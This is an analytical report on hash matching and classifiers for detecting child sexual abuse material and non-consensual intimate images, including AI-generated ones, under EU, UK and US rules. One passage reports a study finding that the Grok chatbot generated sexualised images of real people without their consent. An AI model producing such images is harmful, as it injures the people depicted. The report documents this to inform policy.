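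The most direct measure of StopNCII's effect is the number of matches that platforms have reviewed and confirmed. Each one means that a platform recognised an intimate image someone had asked it to block. By the end of August 2025, platforms had confirmed 37,772 matches, against about 1.85 million hashes, or one for every 49 hashes. The ratio is hard to interpret. A single picture can produce many matches, and many of the pictures may never have reached a partner platform, perhaps because the person who threatened to share them never did.

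Microsoft's total for Bing alone is much higher than StopNCII's, at 268,899 images acted on by August 2024. Bing removes search results for pictures that are already on other websites, while StopNCII's total mainly records attempted uploads. The two totals probably count different events, and neither measures how many people saw an image.

### Two gaps in EU law

A change in EU law created the nearest thing to an experiment on scanning. In December 2020, EU rules protecting the confidentiality of electronic messages began to cover messaging apps and webmail, with no exception for finding CSAM. According to Thorn's *A new child safety gap in Europe* (2026), many companies continued scanning and accepted the legal risk, while others stopped. Facebook was among those that stopped. A temporary exemption, the ePrivacy derogation, restored the legal basis for scanning in the summer of 2021.

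The IWF and *An Uncertain Path Forward* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, both state that reports to NCMEC from accounts in the EU fell by 58% in 18 weeks. Thorn gives the same percentage, but for a fall in files "in a single year". The 18-week period is probably right, because it is more precise and two sources give it.

The fall in reports is fairly strong evidence that scanning produces reports, because companies stopped scanning due to a legal oversight, not because abuse had become rarer. The published percentage only compares reports before and after the change, so a comparison with accounts outside the EU over the same weeks would strengthen the evidence. Meta may account for much of the fall, since it stated in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that it reports more to NCMEC than any of its peers.

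The exemption expired on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament and the EU's member states failed to agree on an extension. Thorn predicted that this gap would be "likely far worse" than the first. But Manaud reports in *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation* that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the day after the exemption expired that they would keep scanning. The European Commission declined to comment on whether this was legal.

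There are few data on what followed. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, found that Germany's federal police were still receiving over 10,000 reports a month in late June, and that the end of the law had made no difference. This figure covers one country and was taken before the gap had ended. In the first gap, a major source of reports stopped scanning and the total collapsed. In 2026, four of the largest firms kept scanning, as they had said they would, and the German total held up. The 2026 gap therefore tested the effect of removing legal permission to scan, but it offers little evidence about what happens when scanning stops.

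Better data may be slow to appear. CADE's *European Union* notes that the expired law had required companies to send national authorities and the Commission structured reports of the abuse they detected. That duty lapsed along with the permission to scan. The IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* argues that the 2026 gap "exposed the consequences of political delays", but the fall in reports it cites happened in 2020.

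The EU restored the exemption on 31 July 2026, and it now runs until 3 April 2028. According to Thorn, the Parliament had wanted to limit scanning to known images, while the Commission and the member states wanted it to include new material and attempts to groom children. Under the Parliament's version, companies would have had no clear legal basis for scanning private messages for new AI-generated images. The IWF says the restored exemption also covers unknown material.

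Negotiations on a permanent law continue. Freshfields reports that the member states have dropped the idea of compulsory scanning and would make voluntary scanning permanent, with a review of compulsory detection within three years.

### Why the number of reports can mislead

A simple formula helps to explain why a 58% fall in reports says nothing about whether abuse rose or fell:

reports = abusive files shared × share that companies scan × recall

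Suppose people share 100,000 abusive files, companies scan 80% of them, the tools catch half of what they scan, and companies file one report for each file they detect. That gives 40,000 reports. A 58% fall would leave 16,800, but very different situations could produce that number.

| Situation | Files shared | Share scanned | Recall | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gap | 100,000 | 80% | 50% | 40,000 |
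| Sharing unchanged | 100,000 | 33.6% | 50% | 16,800 |
| Sharing rises by a fifth | 120,000 | 28% | 50% | 16,800 |
| Sharing falls by a fifth | 80,000 | 42% | 50% | 16,800 |

The same problem affects NCMEC's worldwide totals. Reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, but NCMEC warned that this did not mean there was less abuse, according to the campaign group Fight the New Drug. The total fell partly because NCMEC had begun to let companies bundle related reports into one. By contrast, reports of adults enticing children online rose by 158% in 2025, partly because a 2024 US law had required companies to report them.

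When reports fall, police lose some leads that would have helped them find a child. Campaigners often claim that more children are therefore at risk. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how many reports lead to a rescue or an arrest. The 58% figure doesn't measure that, or whether offenders shared more once they knew that some services had stopped looking.

### Duties to match and remove intimate images

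Ofcom's codes under the UK's Online Safety Act already include hash matching for CSAM. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 18 May, extended this to intimate images of adults. It recommends that certain services check content against a database "equivalent to or better than" StopNCII. The measure took effect on 30 September.

The codes only recommend hash matching, but Ofcom (2026) warned in September that firms that do not use it must prove that they curb the spread of NCII by other, equally effective means. Firms that fail in their legal duties can be fined up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

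Ofcom expects the measure to "materially reduce the prevalence" of intimate image abuse on these services. The evidence from StopNCII makes it plausible that more platforms will block more copies, but nobody has yet tested whether prevalence falls as a result. Ofcom could test this during the UK rollout by measuring how easily people can find such images before and after services join.

The first results concern compliance. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) focuses on adult sites and messaging services, where the regulator sees a particularly high risk. By 26 October, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two unnamed adult sites. Several services were connecting to StopNCII. Others had blocked visitors from the UK, which stops most people there from seeing the images, but people abroad, including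 those who know the victim, still can.

Platforms also have to decide what proportion of matches a person should review. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) sets no percentage. It suggests more review if the hashes are unverified or if the platform has set its threshold to favour recall, since both make false matches more likely. Less review may be right if the platform has good reason to trust its system and a delay would leave a harmful image online.

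Under the guidance, platforms should also consider how a false match could harm the person who posted the picture. An adult performer, for example, could lose income. Platforms should check samples of past decisions and examine some abusive images that the system missed. Without examining missed images, a platform could estimate the system's precision but not its recall.

In the United States, by contrast, the Take It Down Act, which is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name, makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, without consent. It became law in May 2025, and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *The 2025 Gratitude Report Is Here* (2025) lists it among the results of the group's campaigning. Since May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical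 copies. A cryptographic hash is enough to find identical copies, but not edited ones.

The 48-hour removal deadline begins when a victim complains, so it applies to images that are already public, and a whole school could be sharing an image during that time. A hash list can stop the next upload within seconds, but only on platforms that use it. The UK is also adding a 48-hour rule, and Ofcom plans to consult on including it in the codes by the end of 2026.

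### Objections and replies

StopNCII and Take It Down depend on victims to create the hashes themselves. This requires a copy of the image, which many victims do not have. They may have been filmed secretly, or have heard about a deepfake of themselves but never seen it. Others do not know that the services exist. SWGfL estimates that over 369,000 women in the UK experience this abuse each year, while StopNCII handled about 785,000 cases worldwide in its first four years. The estimate is rough, because it multiplies a police figure for violence against women by another organisation's figure for the share of such cases that involve intimate images. Even if the estimate were several times too high, most victims would still have no hash.

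Victims need not be the only source of hashes, because a platform that removes an intimate image can calculate its hash and share it. In late 2025 Meta said it would soon start doing this through StopNCII. Such sharing would help people who cannot bear to look for their own images, though somebody still has to report the first copy.

Unverified hashes can be misused. A politician's aide, for instance, could submit an embarrassing but lawful press photograph in the hope that platforms would block it. SWGfL cannot see the picture, so it cannot refuse it. The safeguard is a moderator's review of the first match, which is weakest on small sites with few moderators. StopNCII plans to let those sites prioritise hashes that a platform or a trusted charity has confirmed. They would wait longer for each hash but make fewer mistakes.

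The IWF answers a similar worry about its own list by saying that trusted organisations build it to strict standards. Human grading does make it hard for an outsider to plant a false entry. StopNCII cannot give the same answer, because its purpose is to leave the picture on the victim's device.

Critics also object that the public cannot inspect the lists. For CSAM this is unavoidable, since publishing the images would be a crime and would repeat the harm. Terrorist content is more difficult, because people disagree about where extremism begins, and a news report or a record of war crimes may contain the same footage as propaganda. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, and GIFCT committed to carrying them out in 2025.

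A more serious concern is that a government could add political material to a list. The IWF replies that detection tools "cannot be used to monitor individuals or political content". This may be correct as a description of the law and the organisations' rules, but the software will flag anything whose hash is on the list. Protection against misuse therefore depends on who controls the entries and whether an independent body can audit them.

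End-to-end encryption is the largest technical obstacle to hash matching. Only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company that carries it cannot see the picture or hash it. The renewed EU exemption excludes end-to-end encrypted services, according to CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026).

The IWF proposes "upload prevention", a form of client-side scanning that checks a picture against the list before encryption. It argues that this leaves the encryption intact and works much like a malware scan. Opponents of compulsory scanning have called it mass surveillance and incompatible with end-to-end encryption. The IWF is right that the cipher would not change, but people use encrypted services so that nobody else examines their messages, and a check on the device would examine them, even if it looked only for known images. How intrusive the check would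 be depends largely on what happens after a match. Software that silently blocks a picture reveals much less than software that reports the sender, although it also gives the police nothing to investigate.

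## What hash matching misses and still catches when images are generated

A hash function works the same way on generated images as on photographs, so a platform can match a synthetic image only if a list already contains a file that looks much the same. Whether it does depends on whether a model produced the image from scratch, somebody used AI to edit an existing photograph, or somebody copied a synthetic image that reviewers had already listed.

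### Images generated from scratch

A newly generated picture will almost never match on its first upload, because nobody has had a chance to list it. This is true even if it shows a child who appears in thousands of listed files, because a hash records a picture's layout and not who is in it.

A model occasionally reproduces one of its training images almost exactly, and that output could match the original's hash. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found only 109 near-copies among 350,000 of the most duplicated training images (about 0.03%). Models memorise duplicated images more readily than others.

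### Edits of an existing photograph

Some techniques start from an existing picture of a real person. Mai and colleagues list face swaps, style transfer and inpainting, in which a model redraws part of the picture. The edited picture can still match a hash list if the original is on the list and the edit leaves most of its layout intact.

When a nudification tool alters an ordinary holiday photograph, hash matching misses the result because neither the original nor the new image is on a hash list. If the original is a known abuse image, whether the edited version matches depends on how much of the frame changes. There appears to be no public test of perceptual hashes on AI edits of abuse images. The closest evidence is the Australian police test, in which PDQ matched images with a short piece of added text much more reliably than images with a large opaque logo. By analogy, an image with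 a small local edit would often still match, but a redrawn scene would not.

The similarity between an original and its edit can also harm the victim. If a fake nude keeps the pose and background of the holiday photograph, the two hashes may be close. Once the fake is on a list, a platform could flag the original when its owner posts it. A moderator would see the mistake at once, but a fully automatic system would block the photograph without human review.

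Edits of abuse material appear to be common. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 145,000 reports in 2025 of people using AI to engage with or alter an existing CSAM file, compared with about 7,000 of people generating or possessing AI-made CSAM. The comparison is rough because another 133,000 reports did not specify how the person had used AI. An AI service that hashes uploads can recognise a starting file that is on a hash list, even if the edited result could not match any list. NCMEC does not say how many of the starting files were listed.

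### Copies of a synthetic image

Once reviewers have added a synthetic image to a hash list, later copies match as reliably as copies of a photograph. Two cases involving explicit AI images of public figures show the difference that listing makes. Both went to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

In one case, Meta had already put the image in a Media Matching Service bank, a store of images that its reviewers have judged to break its rules. Its systems removed the new post automatically. In the other case, the image was not in a bank. Meta automatically closed a user's appeal, and the post stayed on Instagram until the Board selected the case. Meta then removed the post and later added the image to a bank.

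### A simple model of coverage

Three quantities determine how much a hash list can block:

share of uploads blocked = (share of uploads made after listing) × (share on services that use the list) × (recall on altered copies)

The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements. They assume that 80% of uploads go to services that use the list, and that those services recognise 90% of the copies they receive.

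| Situation | Made after listing | On services using the list | Recall | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image uploaded 500 times, listed after 20 | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 69% |
| 500 images uploaded once each | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0% |

When the 500 uploads are copies of a single image, platforms block about 346 of them. Of the rest, 20 come before the image is listed, 96 go to services that don't use the list, and about 38 are copies that the software fails to recognise. When the uploads are 500 different images, each is uploaded before it is listed, so better hash functions and more services using the list would make no difference.

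Most real situations would fall in between. If people upload 100 images five times each, and reviewers list each one after its second upload, platforms block 43% of uploads. Listing can be useful even if an image doesn't go viral, as long as people keep uploading it after it is listed. If reviewers listed the single image after 250 uploads instead of 20, the share blocked would drop from 69% to 36%.

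A victim can sometimes get an image listed before anyone publishes it. *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (Gioino, 2026) reports that blackmailers now send their targets realistic sexual images that the targets never took. The target then has a copy to hash. If they register it before the blackmailer posts it, the same assumptions give a 72% chance of blocking the image even if it is uploaded only once. The blackmailer can still generate another image, which would need its own hash.

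The model counts uploads but not how many people see each one. It also treats the three quantities as independent, but someone blocked on one service may try another that does not use the list, which would lower the share blocked.

### How often people re-share synthetic images

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often people re-share synthetic images, so it is unknown which of the two examples in the table is closer to reality.

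NCMEC has some of the necessary data. It counts how many of the files companies send it are unique, but it does not give separate figures for AI-generated files. Its staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. Publishing the number of unique files among them would answer much of the question.

Most companies could not supply the figure because they do not know which of their files are synthetic. Over the same three years they marked only about 11,000 files as AI-generated, although NCMEC added an option for this to its reporting form in October 2023. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which draws on 52 interviews, found that mainstream platforms report the CSAM they discover without systematically trying to determine whether AI made it.

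The Internet Watch Foundation's (IWF) figures count synthetic files but don't measure how often people copy them. In 2024, its analysts found 7,063 realistic AI images and videos through 193 reports, or about 37 per report. In 2025 the average was about 16. One web address therefore often holds a collection, which may be one person's new output or a set that people have passed from site to site.

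Evidence suggests that people do pass synthetic images on. In the Spanish school case, boys circulated the fakes on WhatsApp and Telegram. In February 2025, a police operation across 19 countries identified 273 suspects linked to a group that distributed fully AI-generated CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation finds people advertising AI-generated material for sale on the open web. A seller with many customers has a reason to supply the same files repeatedly.

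However, much of this copying happens where hash lists are not checked. Pupils swap images in private chats, and sellers often direct buyers to encrypted apps. A fake could reach every phone in a school without passing through any service that checks a list. In the model, the share of uploads made after listing is then high, but the share made on services that use the list is low.

Copies could also accumulate on forums. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied 4chan and two unnamed forums. On one of the unnamed forums, the section for fakes held 104,418 posts by 12,151 contributors, in threads that mostly concerned one person each. Posts on the other contained anything from a few images to thousands. The researchers collected no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not tell new ones from reposts. They found no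 evidence of takedowns on any of the three sites, so even perfect matching elsewhere would leave these collections online.

Other evidence is closer to the example of 500 separate images. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) sampled public conversations with Grok, the chatbot built into X, between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and analysed 50,041 in which it had produced an image. In about 3%, or roughly 1,500, Grok had made a sexualised image of a real person without their consent, usually by editing a picture. Grok replies publicly in the same thread, so the image is online as soon as it exists.

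X uses StopNCII's hash list, but no list can contain an image that Grok has just made. The study did not measure how often people reposted these images. Some may have spread widely, and a hash list could have caught the later copies.

People also share tools for making images. In December 2025, Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) analysts found 202 models on offer in a single dark web forum. Some of the models produced likenesses of identified victims. The IWF has also found subscription sites where customers generate images of a child of their choice. Twenty customers of such a site may have no file in common.

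Abusers may also be shifting from celebrities to private individuals. Mai and colleagues cite a study of nudification on 4chan in which non-celebrities made up 55.8% of targets, up from 4.7% in earlier research. Strangers are probably less interested in a fake of a pupil than in one of a film star, so this shift could mean more images with fewer copies of each.

The evidence suggests that people upload many images only once or twice and share a few widely. Meta's 2020 figures for reported material showed this pattern. If synthetic images follow it too, hash lists could block a substantial share of uploads while missing most of the distinct images. The lists would then protect victims of widely shared fakes much better than a victim whose classmate makes a new one every week.

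### What unlimited variants cost

Hash list maintainers have to review each new file, while a generator can make another in seconds. Reviewing one file blocks about 346 uploads in the single-image example, but reviewing all 500 files in the 500-image example blocks none.

Analysts still recognise few AI files compared with the total they handle. NCMEC labelled more than 14.6 million files of all kinds in 2025 alone, so the 158,000 AI files from three years equal about 1% of that number. The 8,029 AI images and videos that the IWF assessed in 2025 make up at most 2.5% of the files it newly listed that year. Both percentages exclude any AI files that analysts mistook for photographs.

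Analysts could save time by prioritizing images that have turned up more than once, but they cannot ignore the others, because a picture seen only once may show a real child in danger. A large number of variants would therefore also slow the listing of new photographs.

Each hash added to the list slightly increases the chance of a false match, even if nobody uploads that image again. *MONET* (2026) gives an example from the construction of a large image collection. Its developers used the 64-bit pHash to find duplicates and removed more than 21 million images, but they also found groups of unrelated pictures whose hashes differed by a single bit. However, a tolerant hash may cover several nearly identical variants, which would keep the list shorter.

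Delays in banking images affect private individuals most. Meta told the Oversight Board that it used media reports to help decide which images to bank, but newspapers are unlikely to hear about fakes of, say, a pupil. Neowin's *Meta should improve safety mechanisms for the victims of explicit AI deepfakes* quotes the Board's objection that using media reports this way helps public figures but not private ones.

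Children in the UK can report an image directly through Report Remove, but not every image qualifies for the IWF's list of criminal images. Of the 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, 268 involved imagery that met the legal threshold for CSAM, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). The IWF could not add anything from the other 152 reports, more than a third, to its list, even though a fake that falls below the threshold can still humiliate a child.

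### The claim that hashing is obsolete

Hash matching misses a new AI-generated image on first upload but can catch copies once its hash is on a list. Gioino accounts only for the first upload when she writes that traditional hashing "cannot identify AI-generated content" because each synthetic image is technically new. She gives the example of a Statue of Liberty photograph that gets a completely new fingerprint after a tiny change to one pixel, which happens with cryptographic hashes but not perceptual ones. Her article draws on an interview with Thorn, which develops classifiers and other detection tools.

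Resolver, which sells a classifier service called Athena, makes a stronger claim. Its product director, McAuley, argues in *Known vs. Unknown CSAM* that hash matching is "no longer enough" and that relying on it alone leaves "up to 90% of unseen threats" undetected. But hash matching misses essentially all unseen files. The 90% figure seems to come from Resolver's own testing with partners, in which 90% of the CSAM it identified did not match known lists.

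McAuley gives no sample size or method for that test. If the partners had already removed files that matched a list, nearly everything left for the classifier to find would have been new. Meta's finding that more than 90% of its reported material consisted of copies or lookalikes has the opposite bias, so neither figure gives the true proportion of new files. McAuley also calls hash matching an essential foundation, so she is arguing for supplementing it.

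Google says that hash matching and machine learning together found 99.57% of the content it reported to NCMEC in the second half of 2025, but does not say how much each contributed.

According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the 380,000 reports Amazon made in the first half of 2025 were all hash matches to known CSAM that Amazon had found while checking AI training data, and none involved an AI-generated image. News coverage had described the reports as part of a massive spike in AI-generated CSAM.

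*CaseLinker* (2026), a paper on software for analysing child-exploitation cases, more accurately describes hash systems as highly effective on known material and unable to detect anything new. A rise in generated images does not reduce how many copies of known files these systems block. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 copies of known files and blocks 690 of them. If people also upload 1,000 generated images once each, the share of abusive uploads it blocks falls from 69% to about 35%, but it still blocks 690 files. Switching hash matching off because the percentage had fallen would let those 690 through as well, unless another tool caught them.

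## Classifiers for images nobody has seen before

A classifier is a model trained to estimate whether a file belongs to a category, such as CSAM. It does not need an earlier copy of the file, so a platform can use it to flag a new photograph or a newly generated image on its first upload, which hash matching cannot do. In the earlier example of 500 generated images uploaded once each, hash lists blocked none. A classifier with 90% recall would block 360 if services handling 80% of the uploads ran it. But a classifier also flags some harmless pictures, and nobody has checked a new image before the classifier scores it.

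### Training and running a classifier

Developers start with a large set of images that people have labelled abusive or harmless. A neural network gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and the training software adjusts the network until abusive images tend to score high and harmless ones low. The developers then test the network on labelled images kept out of the training set.

Getting images to train and test these classifiers is difficult. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), which the consultancy PUBLIC wrote for the regulator, notes that UK law allows access to abuse material in defined cases, but that few organisations qualify to handle it. Those that qualify need secure premises and formal agreements with whoever holds the data. A developer without such access may have to send its software to an authorised organisation and get back only the trained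 model or the test results.

Another approach uses two models trained on lawful pictures. One detects nudity or sexual activity, and the other estimates the age of the people shown. The platform flags a picture if the first model's score is high and the second model's age estimate is low. This avoids training on abuse images, but it makes predictable mistakes. A family photograph of a toddler in the bath may meet both conditions, while a sexualised picture of a clothed child may not meet the first. The ages of older teenagers are hard to estimate, both for the model and for human analysts. A network trained on real abuse images can learn some of these distinctions directly.

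A platform would typically use a classifier together with a hash list:

1. The software compares an upload with the hash list.
2. If there is no match, the classifier gives the picture a score.
3. The software flags the picture if the score is above a threshold that the platform has chosen.
4. A trained reviewer looks at the flagged picture.
5. If it is abusive, the platform removes and reports it, and an organisation such as NCMEC or the IWF can add its hash to a list.

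Ofcom's 2025 draft guidance on automated detection let platforms choose the threshold. A platform could aim for high recall and employ more reviewers to catch the errors, or aim for high precision to protect users from wrongful action.

Classifiers are much less useful for intimate images of adults, because software can recognise nudity but not consent. For NCII, platforms still depend mainly on hash lists and reports from victims.

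### Detectors of AI-generated images

A detector of AI-generated images estimates whether a model made a picture, whatever the picture shows. *A Practical Synthesis of Detecting AI-Generated Textual, Visual, and Audio Content* (Cao, 2025) describes three main automated methods. Some detectors look for statistical traces, such as the faint repeating textures that certain generators leave when they enlarge an image. Others are neural networks trained on labelled examples of real and generated pictures. A third kind looks for a watermark, a hidden pattern that the generator adds to its output, so it works only if the generator's developer included one.

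Sharing a picture compresses and resizes it, which can obscure the traces. Cao also finds that detectors tend to lag behind new types of generator. A good test result from last year may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector handles images from a model released last month.

Even a perfect detector of AI-generated images could not find CSAM by itself. Suppose that one million of 10 million uploads are AI-generated and 50 of those are abusive. The detector would flag all one million, of which 99.995% would not be abusive, and it would miss every photograph of real abuse.

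A synthetic image can still be illegal and harmful, since realistic synthetic CSAM is illegal in the UK and may start from a photograph of real abuse. Knowing that an image is synthetic can help police decide whether a child needs rescuing, but mistaking a real photograph for a synthetic one could delay the search for the victim. It is safer to establish whether an image is abusive before determining how it was made.

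A CSAM classifier can work without information about an image's origin, so it can flag synthetic abuse images as well as photographs of abuse. But its recall may differ between the two. If it was trained only on photographs, it could give lower scores to generated images with unusual textures or lighting. A useful test would measure recall separately for photographs, AI-edited images and fully generated images, and include output from generators released after the classifier was trained.

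### False alarms when abuse is rare

The false-alarm rate, which Ofcom calls the false positive rate, is the share of harmless files that a tool wrongly flags. As with hash matching, even a very low rate produces many errors when nearly all uploads are harmless.

Suppose users upload 10 million pictures, of which 100 are abusive, and the classifier has 90% recall. It catches 90 of the abusive pictures and misses 10. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless pictures. Its precision, the share of flagged pictures that are abusive, is therefore 90 ÷ 10,090, or 0.9%. The table repeats the calculation for lower false-alarm rates.

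| False-alarm rate | Abusive pictures caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

These rows describe four different tools with the same recall. A platform that tried to move down the table by raising one tool's threshold would also lower that tool's recall.

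The first tool classifies 99.9% of pictures correctly, yet 99% of the pictures it flags are harmless. A tool that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier finds rare material.

At 30 seconds per picture, one reviewer would need about 84 hours to check the 10,090 pictures the first tool would flag, but less than two hours to check the third tool's 190. Each false alarm also means that a stranger may look at a user's harmless picture.

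Precision rises when abuse is more common. On a file-sharing site where one upload in 1,000 is abusive, 10 million uploads would include 10,000 abusive files. The first tool would catch 9,000 of them and raise about 9,990 false alarms, so its precision would be 47% instead of 0.9%. This is a good reason to start with high-risk services, where the same software catches more abusive files for each harmless file it flags.

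### Published accuracy figures

The mix of files in a test can make a classifier look much more precise than it would be in use. Suppose a developer tests the 0.1% tool on 1,000 abusive images and 1,000 harmless ones. It would correctly flag 900 abusive images and wrongly flag one harmless one. The developer could truthfully report 99.9% precision, though the same tool had 0.9% precision in the example above. Recall and the false-alarm rate do not depend on this mix, so they are more useful to a platform choosing a tool, provided the test images resemble its uploads.

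The figures from Google and Resolver described earlier contain neither measure, and they do not separate photographs from synthetic images.

An independent tester would need lawful access to abuse images and a very large set of harmless ones. With 10,000 harmless images, a tool with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would raise one false alarm on average, and none in more than a third of such tests. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.001%, a tester would need to run about 300,000 harmless images without a false alarm. PUBLIC's study for Ofcom adds that the harmless images should be diverse and include borderline cases. For CSAM, those could include family photographs, medical images and pictures of adults who look young.

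Ofcom said in November 2026 that it had "a high degree of confidence" only in detection tools for CSAM images. Ofcom is independent, so its judgement counts for more than a vendor's advertising, but its statement gives no recall or false-alarm rate. Without both, a platform cannot use the calculation above to estimate how many errors its reviewers would face.

### Ofcom's rules of 16 November 2026

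Ofcom announced new measures under the Online Safety Act in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). The measures will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Martin's *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (2026) gives the most detailed account of their limits.

| Measure | Services | Action |
|---|---|---|
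| Wider hash matching for CSAM | pornography sites | compare content with known material and remove matches |
| Hash matching for terrorist material | other platforms | do the same for known terrorist content |
| Detection of unseen CSAM | file-sharing services and the largest social networks | use automated tools on publicly shared content |
| Removal of users | all platforms that host user-shared content | permanently ban adults found sharing CSAM or grooming children |
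| Action on encrypted groups | encrypted chat services | assess a whole group from signs outside its messages |
| Children's feeds | platforms that recommend content to children | keep out suspected terrorist, hate, suicide and self-harm content |

*Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026), a government announcement, focuses on hash matching and states that platforms can remove a match "without anyone having to see it first". That is reasonable for a close match to an entry on a carefully checked list, but a classifier's result on a new image needs more caution.

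The announcement also says that "all other platforms" will have to match terrorist material. The 2025 proposals were narrower. *Ofcom File Scanning* (2025), a briefing from the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, says they covered large services at medium or high risk, and file-storage and file-sharing services at high risk. The government's phrase may be loose shorthand for the services the final measure covers.

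Detection of previously unseen CSAM is the most important change for AI-generated images. Under the 2025 proposals, it would have applied to file-storage and file-sharing services of any size if they had a high risk of CSAM images. Including small services matters because even a small image host can hold a large collection. However, the final measure covers only content that users share publicly, so it applies to a new fake of a child posted openly on a large social network but not to the same picture sent to a private school chat.

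The bans apply to adults, and platforms must try to stop banned users from returning. Ofcom allows exceptions for victims and potentially for people who promptly report images they did not want. Without these exceptions, someone could get another user banned by sending them CSAM.

Ofcom dropped a proposal for automatic fraud detection and will consult in 2027 on tackling other harms. It also decided not to limit, for now, how other users can comment on children's livestreams, send gifts during them or record them, because the government plans to ban under-16s from social media.

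These measures, like the hash matching of intimate images, are recommendations in codes of practice, although ministers and news reports say platforms "must" take them. Ofcom's *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2024) explains that a company that follows the codes counts as having met the relevant legal duties.

### Minimum accuracy standards

Ofcom can also issue a technology notice, a stronger measure that requires a particular service either to use accredited software to find CSAM in public or private communications, or to make its best efforts to develop or obtain suitable technology. For terrorist content, a notice can cover only public communications. Ofcom can issue a notice only if it considers it necessary and proportionate.

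Accredited software has to meet minimum standards of accuracy. The government published the final version in UK government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. The scoring system appears in the May draft, Ofcom's *Minimum Standards of Accuracy in the Detection of Terrorism and CSEA Content* (2026). Under the draft, assessors judge evidence from the developer on four principles:

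- technical performance, including test results and the quality of the data
- fairness, including checks for bias between groups of people
- robustness, including reliability over time and resistance to attacks
- maintainability, including plans for updates and quality checks.

Each principle has several objectives, and Ofcom sets questions about each one. An answer earns five points for robust and comprehensive evidence, one point for evidence with notable limitations, and none for missing or misleading evidence. Assessors convert the total for each objective into a score out of 100.

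To pass, a tool must score at least 80 on the performance metrics objective, 40 on every other objective and 60 on each principle. If the performance objective had five questions, a tool with four strong answers and one limited answer would earn 21 of 25 points, a score of 84, and pass that objective. With three strong answers and two limited ones, it would earn 17 points, a score of 68, and fail.

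The draft also requires an overall weighted average of 60, with technical performance, fairness and robustness each counting for 30% and maintainability for 10%. This requirement is redundant, because a tool that scores at least 60 on all four principles must also average at least 60.

These scores measure the quality of the developer's evidence, so a score of 80 does not mean that the tool catches 80% of abusive files. Developers must measure their tool's false positive rate and show that the tool suits its intended setting, but the draft sets no maximum rate and no minimum recall. Two accredited tools could therefore produce very different numbers of false alarms.

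Ofcom had considered testing the tools itself or appointing someone to do so. Under its 2024 proposal, tools would have had to meet thresholds based on the performance of the other applicants. Such tests would have identified the best tools, but even those could have been inadequate. According to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing in May 2026 and recommended accreditation based on an audit.

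PUBLIC had estimated the cost of both options:

| Scheme | First-year cost | Yearly cost after that |
|---|---|---|
| Audit only | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £146,000 to £628,000 |
| Audit and independent tests | £1.2 million to £9.3 million | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

Independent tests would also have needed lawful access to abuse images and a secure place to use them. PUBLIC warned that such tests might discourage developers from applying. These are real obstacles, but the estimates are modest for a national scheme that could require companies to scan private messages. Published results would let platforms compare tools and let the public judge how many flags would likely be wrong. An audit can check whether the developer's testing was sound, but it does not produce a second set of measurements.

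By 16 November, Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool. PUBLIC expected accreditation to take four to nine months per applicant once the scheme was running, so notices requiring particular tools may not be issued for some time.

### Missing context and wrongful reports

In SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), British internet lawyer Graham Smith raises several objections to the 2025 proposals. One is that automated tools can analyse only a post and perhaps some other data from the same platform, while the facts that would show whether someone has committed an offence may be elsewhere.

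This objection is strongest for offences such as fraud, where an advertisement may look the same whether or not the seller is honest. It is weaker for CSAM, because the picture usually contains most of the evidence. Context can still matter, for example when a parent photographs a child's rash for a doctor. Ofcom accepted in its consultation that such technology does not always handle nuance and context as people do, but said platforms would have to balance precision against recall and have people review an appropriate proportion of the results. Ofcom later dropped fraud detection, which partly meets Smith's objection.

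His criticism of the missing error limits is harder to answer. The 2025 draft listed factors for platforms to consider but set no acceptable level of false alarms and no fixed proportion for human review. Two similar services could make very different choices, and Ofcom acknowledged that the effect on freedom of expression could vary significantly between services. Smith argues that users could not predict how the rules would affect their posts, and that the rules might therefore fail the human rights requirement that restrictions on speech have a clear legal basis. Ofcom considered the interference proportionate, given the safeguards and the severity of the harms.

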